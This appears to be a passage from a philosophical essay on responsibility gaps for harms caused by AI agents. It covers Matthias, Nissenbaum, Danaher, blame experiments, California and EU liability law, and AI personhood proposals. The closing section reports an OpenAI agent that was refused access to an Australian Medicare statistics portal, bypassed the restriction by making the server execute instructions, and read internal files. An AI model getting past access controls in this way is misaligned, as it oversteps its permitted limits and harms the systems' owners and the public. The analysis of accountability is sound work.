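Matthias says little about why the machine itself is not responsible. Sparrow tries to explain this with his argument about the robotic aircraft. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. A legislature can make a manufacturer pay for harm the manufacturer could not have controlled, as long as the law does not treat the payment as proof of fault.

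The first premise is more doubtful, because it does not specify what the person must control. The manufacturer controlled whether to sell lifts that learn, even though it could not control how long the executive waited. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it may be the one that matters for most real harms.

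### Many hands

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) gave another reason why nobody seems to answer for harm done by computers. She called it the problem of many hands, a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used about government officials. One of her examples was the Therac-25, where different people made the coding errors, left out the interlocks and ignored the error messages, and nobody decided to give a patient an overdose.

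This differs from Matthias's problem because the people in Nissenbaum's cases controlled their own parts of the work. Someone may well be to blame, but it is hard to find out who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly notes that when complex systems fail, people expect an explanation that nobody can easily give. Better records would help with the problem of many hands, but not with a harm that nobody could have controlled.

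Both problems could arise at bed 14. One company trained the language model, another built the agent, a hospital manager wrote the instruction about the reserve tank, and an engineer connected the valves without a mechanical lock. Each might have assumed someone else had checked what would happen to an occupied bed.

If all four knew that the valves had no lock, and any one of them could have had one fitted, each may be fully to blame for doing nothing, because sharing blame with others does not in itself reduce it.

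Nissenbaum also criticised three habits that make the problem worse: treating software faults as inevitable, blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while refusing liability for it. She recommended strict liability, which makes producers pay for the harm their products do even if the producers were not careless.

### A developer who expects an accident of some kind

Suppose the developer of the hospital's agent had tested it on 1,000 simulated nights. On six of them the agent did something dangerous, and it was different each time. Once it muted an alarm, and once it sent the only porter to another building. The developer found no common cause and could not predict what the agent would do next. At that rate, a hospital should expect about two dangerous nights a year (365 × 6/1,000 = 2.19). The developer sold the agent anyway, without a lock to hold open the valves of occupied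 beds. In its third month the agent closed the valve to bed 14, which it had never done in a test.

By Matthias's reasoning, the developer is not responsible for the valve closing, because the developer could not have predicted it. He dismisses statistics of this kind. He says that knowing 97 percent of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so it does not help us decide who is responsible.

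But people do become responsible by ignoring such statistics. A drunk driver does not know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, and nobody excuses him for that. Someone who takes a risk high enough to make the act wrong can be to blame for the harm even if he could not have described it beforehand. The developer is in much the same position as the driver.

Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He thinks responsibility is a flexible set of practices, such as asking for explanations and demanding that someone put things right, and that we can extend these practices to new technology. The hospital can ask the developer why it sold the agent after those six nights, and it can correct the agent. But correcting the agent is a way of managing it, which Strawson would class under the objective attitude, and we can do it without blaming anybody.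 Tigard is right that we would have plenty to do after the death, but there may be no fitting target for blame if the developer did nothing wrong.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more clearly when one occurs and to explain why it would be bad. The developer's case supports the first challenge, since the developer's ignorance of the exact fault does not create a gap.

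To test the second, suppose a much more careful developer had run a million simulated nights without a dangerous one and fitted a lock, which then failed for a reason nobody could have known. Perhaps nobody would be to blame for the patient's death, as nobody is to blame when lightning kills a walker. The family would still want an explanation and might need money, but the hospital could owe them these things without being at fault.

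People can be to blame for choosing an unsafe agent, so a hospital would not necessarily escape blame by replacing a nurse with one. This is a reply to an objection one might make to Königs's comparison with lightning, which is that nobody can arrange for lightning, but a hospital can choose to use an agent. If that choice let the hospital escape blame, it would have a bad reason to replace the nurse, and this would be a serious problem.

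Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that a harm done by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as its designers, manufacturer or regulators. They see the real problem as a *control gap*, in which a machine has less control over what it does than it would need to keep the risk morally acceptable.

Their account is the clearest on whether the developer is to blame. Two dangerous nights a year is a lot for a system that controls oxygen, and a lock would have made the valves safer, so the developer is to blame for leaving a control gap. The account depends on a standard of acceptable risk, which is hard to set. If tired human staff had caused three dangerous nights a year, the agent would have been an improvement, but that would not excuse the developer if a cheap lock could have removed much of the remaining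 danger.

Even so, the developer is to blame only for recklessness. A nurse who closed the valve knowing that the patient would die might be guilty of murder, but nobody in this case is.

### The wish for a culprit

John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, argues that this difference will trouble people. By retributive blame he means the kind that calls for punishment because the wrongdoer deserves it. His argument has four main steps:

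1. When an agent causes a serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it, either that agent or someone responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of these harms.
3. Neither the robots nor the people behind them will usually deserve retributive blame for what the robots do.
4. Therefore people will often want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

Compensation cannot close this gap, because a family can receive a large payment and still feel that nobody has answered for the death. Danaher worries that the public may find a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. He also sees an opportunity for those who think we should care less about retribution.

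The third step is too broad if it covers developers who ignore known dangers, since courts do punish reckless people. But such a developer deserves punishment for the risk it took, and someone who sees the agent as a murderer may find that punishment inadequate.

The first step is a claim about psychology, and several experiments are relevant to it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver steered the car and a second could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the first driver was steering safely until the second took over and hit the pedestrian, so only the second had made a mistake. In others, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both had made mistakes.

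Awad and colleagues found that when only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The team concluded that the public might react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that juries might therefore be a poor way to set safety standards for them.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart (2021) studied why people blame machines. Their 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and the system's sophistication varied between groups. Participants blamed the system more if they thought it knew about the risk, and they were more willing to think so if it was more sophisticated. The results also suggest that participants blamed the user less when the system was more sophisticated.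 Carro and Lagnado's results on bank hacking suggest the same.

These experiments measured blame, which is not quite the same as a wish to punish. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) asked about punishment directly in two studies with a total of 3,559 participants, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. People wanted to punish automated agents for harm even though they did not think the agents had mental states. Yet they did not expect the punishment to deter anyone or satisfy the demand for retribution, and they were unwilling to let the agents own anything that a court could take away.

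Lima and colleagues' result is the best support for Danaher, because the participants wanted a punishment they thought would not work. But all four studies used invented cases, and people given a blame scale for each party may assign some blame simply because the researchers asked. We do not know how a bereaved family would react, or how long that reaction would last.

The experiments also suggest that people may not notice a responsibility gap. They tend to blame somebody or something, such as a human driver who shared control or a machine that seemed to know what it was doing. A nurse who was on duty when the agent closed the valve might be blamed in the same way. Danaher's fear of scapegoats therefore looks better founded than the idea that people will look for a culprit and find none.

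### Two laws that assign the cost

A court can decide who must pay for a death without deciding who deserves blame for it. Legislators in California and the European Union have recently made this easier in cases that involve AI.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code on lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed a federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as its opponents.

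The section does not make anybody liable. The patient's family would still have to prove, for example, that the developer had not taken ordinary care. The developer could still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it leaves available.

The developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent closing the valve, which is close to Matthias's second premise. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant could have predicted every detail. The six dangerous nights would therefore weaken the developer's argument, and a more careful developer would have a much better defence.

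Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, the family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Software counts as a product. According to the Directive's recitals, which precede the rules and give the reasons for them, companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

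The recitals also cover the kind of machine that worried Matthias. A company that builds something that can start to act in ways nobody expected should still have to pay for any harm that results. Manufacturers can often escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market, but this defence fails if the defect is due to software, including updates, that is still under their control.

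If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove that the agent was defective or that the defect caused the death, the court must presume whichever of these the family has shown to be likely. The family would not have to explain how the agent works, and the developer may try to rebut the presumption.

The Directive also eases the problem of many hands. If the company that trained the model and the company that built the agent are both liable, the family can claim the whole sum from either, and the companies then divide it between themselves. A company also owes the family no less because someone else's act contributed to the harm. If a defective program sent the message to the porter at bed 9, the manufacturer would still owe the full sum even though the porter closed the valve.

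One of the remaining defences leaves a version of Matthias's gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Proving only that the company itself did not know is not enough. The developer with six dangerous nights could hardly use this defence, since it already knew that its agent was dangerous. The developer with a million safe nights might succeed. The family would then bear the loss unless their country had set up a compensation fund or removed the defence, which the Directive allows within limits.

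The Directive covers products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. In the 2024 text, the cutoff was after 9 December. Since the old rules continue only for products marketed before 9 December, neither set of rules would have covered products first sold that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

A judgment against a company under the Directive is not evidence that it deserves blame, because a company may have to pay even if it did nothing wrong. A developer may also behave badly and owe nothing because the people it put at risk happened not to be harmed.

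### Suing the agent itself

Both laws assume that there is a person or company to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the law could make the agent itself the defendant in such cases.

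One proposal is modeled on maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can arrest the ship, without anyone having to believe that it is conscious. If nobody pays the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the victim from the proceeds. A court might similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, just as a person may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. An agent could face sanctions and make contracts without having a vote. It would need an "address", such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity, so that a court could find it. They ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give the agent, not whether it really is a person.

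This improves on Stahl's suggestion that we hold software quasi-responsible, because money seized from the agent would reach the victim. But the comparison with ships has limits. A ship is valuable and hard to hide, whereas an agent might keep little money or move it quickly, and someone may have copied its software elsewhere. Arresting a ship also tends to bring its owner to court to get it back, but if an agent has no owner, nobody would appear in court to recover it.

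The proposal is most useful when the agent has no identifiable owner, since the victim would otherwise get nothing. In other cases it could do harm. If the developer of the hospital's agent could register it as a separate legal person with a small bank balance, the family might have to sue the agent for that balance instead of suing the developer. California's law bars developers from using a similar defense, that the AI acted autonomously.

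Leibo and colleagues also hold that moral personhood, like legal personhood, is a status that communities confer, so an agent could be culpable even if no one thought it was conscious. The maritime example does not support this, because a court that sells a ship does not conclude that the ship did anything wrong. And if communities can be wrong about whom they blame, as they have been about whom they exclude, conferring the status is not enough to make an agent blameworthy.

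### The Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent's task was to research public spending on medical care. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on documents the government later tabled in parliament. It describes an internal agent without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

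Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal denied it access, and it bypassed the restriction. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

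None of the reports describes physical harm. The portal held combined statistics, not individual patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or deleted anything. The case is useful here because the three kinds of responsibility are easy to distinguish in it.

| Party | Causal responsibility | Moral responsibility | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
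| The agent | Yes, it found and used the flaw | Doubtful | None |
| OpenAI | Yes, it set the task and ran the agent | Probably for the risk, more clearly for the delay | No penalty expected |
| Services Australia | Yes, its portal had the flaw | Depends on what it should have known | None reported |

Each party passes the but-for test, because the break-in would not have happened as it did without the agent's instructions, OpenAI's decision to run the agent, or the flaw in the portal.

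If a human researcher had been refused access and then broken in, we would blame her, because she would have understood what the refusal meant. The agent may have treated it only as an obstacle. OpenAI could test this by repeating the task on a copy of the portal, with a message explaining that the files were confidential. If the agent usually stopped after such a message, it would seem more responsive to reasons, though that alone would not make it blameworthy.

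OpenAI resembles the developer who expects some kind of accident. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". This is a good reply to a charge of deliberate hacking but not to one of recklessness. Whether OpenAI was reckless depends on what it could have foreseen on 19 June, about three weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

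BOL News describes the incident as part of a training exercise and also as part of an evaluation. If it was training, Matthias's point about trial and error applies, since a system that learns this way has to make mistakes. OpenAI could have foreseen that the agent might make mistakes on other people's websites, even without knowing which ones, and could have let it practise on copies of those sites. By Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's standard, there was probably a control gap, and the people who decided to run the agent without its usual safeguards would be indirectly to blame.

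The delay is easier to judge. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that Information Age reports covered billions of runs. It did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. The people who decided when to report the incident knew what had happened and could have acted sooner, so no responsibility gap excuses them.

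Services Australia was slow too. Its staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and they confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. In June, the agency's systems had also failed to detect the break-in. Any lapse by the agency does not excuse the intruder, but the agency may owe an apology to the people whose information it held. How much it is to blame depends on whether it should have found the flaw earlier.

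The public cannot easily find out who answers when a machine does harm. The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia was one of the participants in the review, which is another reason to publish the findings.

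HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reported that OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament in October that it was up to them whether to report breaches by their agents, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. The article adds that the government plans to introduce such a law in 2027 and to create a regulator.

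The two laws discussed earlier would not have helped much even if they had applied in Australia. California's would have stopped OpenAI from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but a claimant would still have needed to show some harm. The European Union's Directive does not cover cases where the only damage is an infringement of privacy. A manufacturer can also avoid liability under the Directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, and a company might argue this about an agent it was still training or testing. Product liability may therefore offer the least protection against the agents whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

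The government has agreed only to consider options for new criminal penalties, although the HeadTopics article reports them as settled. One option is an offence of failing to prevent harm. Some countries already have a similar offence for bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe and it had no adequate procedures to prevent this. This model is hard to apply to an artificial agent, because breaking into a computer is usually a crime only if the intruder knows the access is unauthorised, and the law does not recognise a guilty mind in software. Parliament would therefore have to define the offence by what the agent did and what the company failed to do, regardless of what the agent knew.
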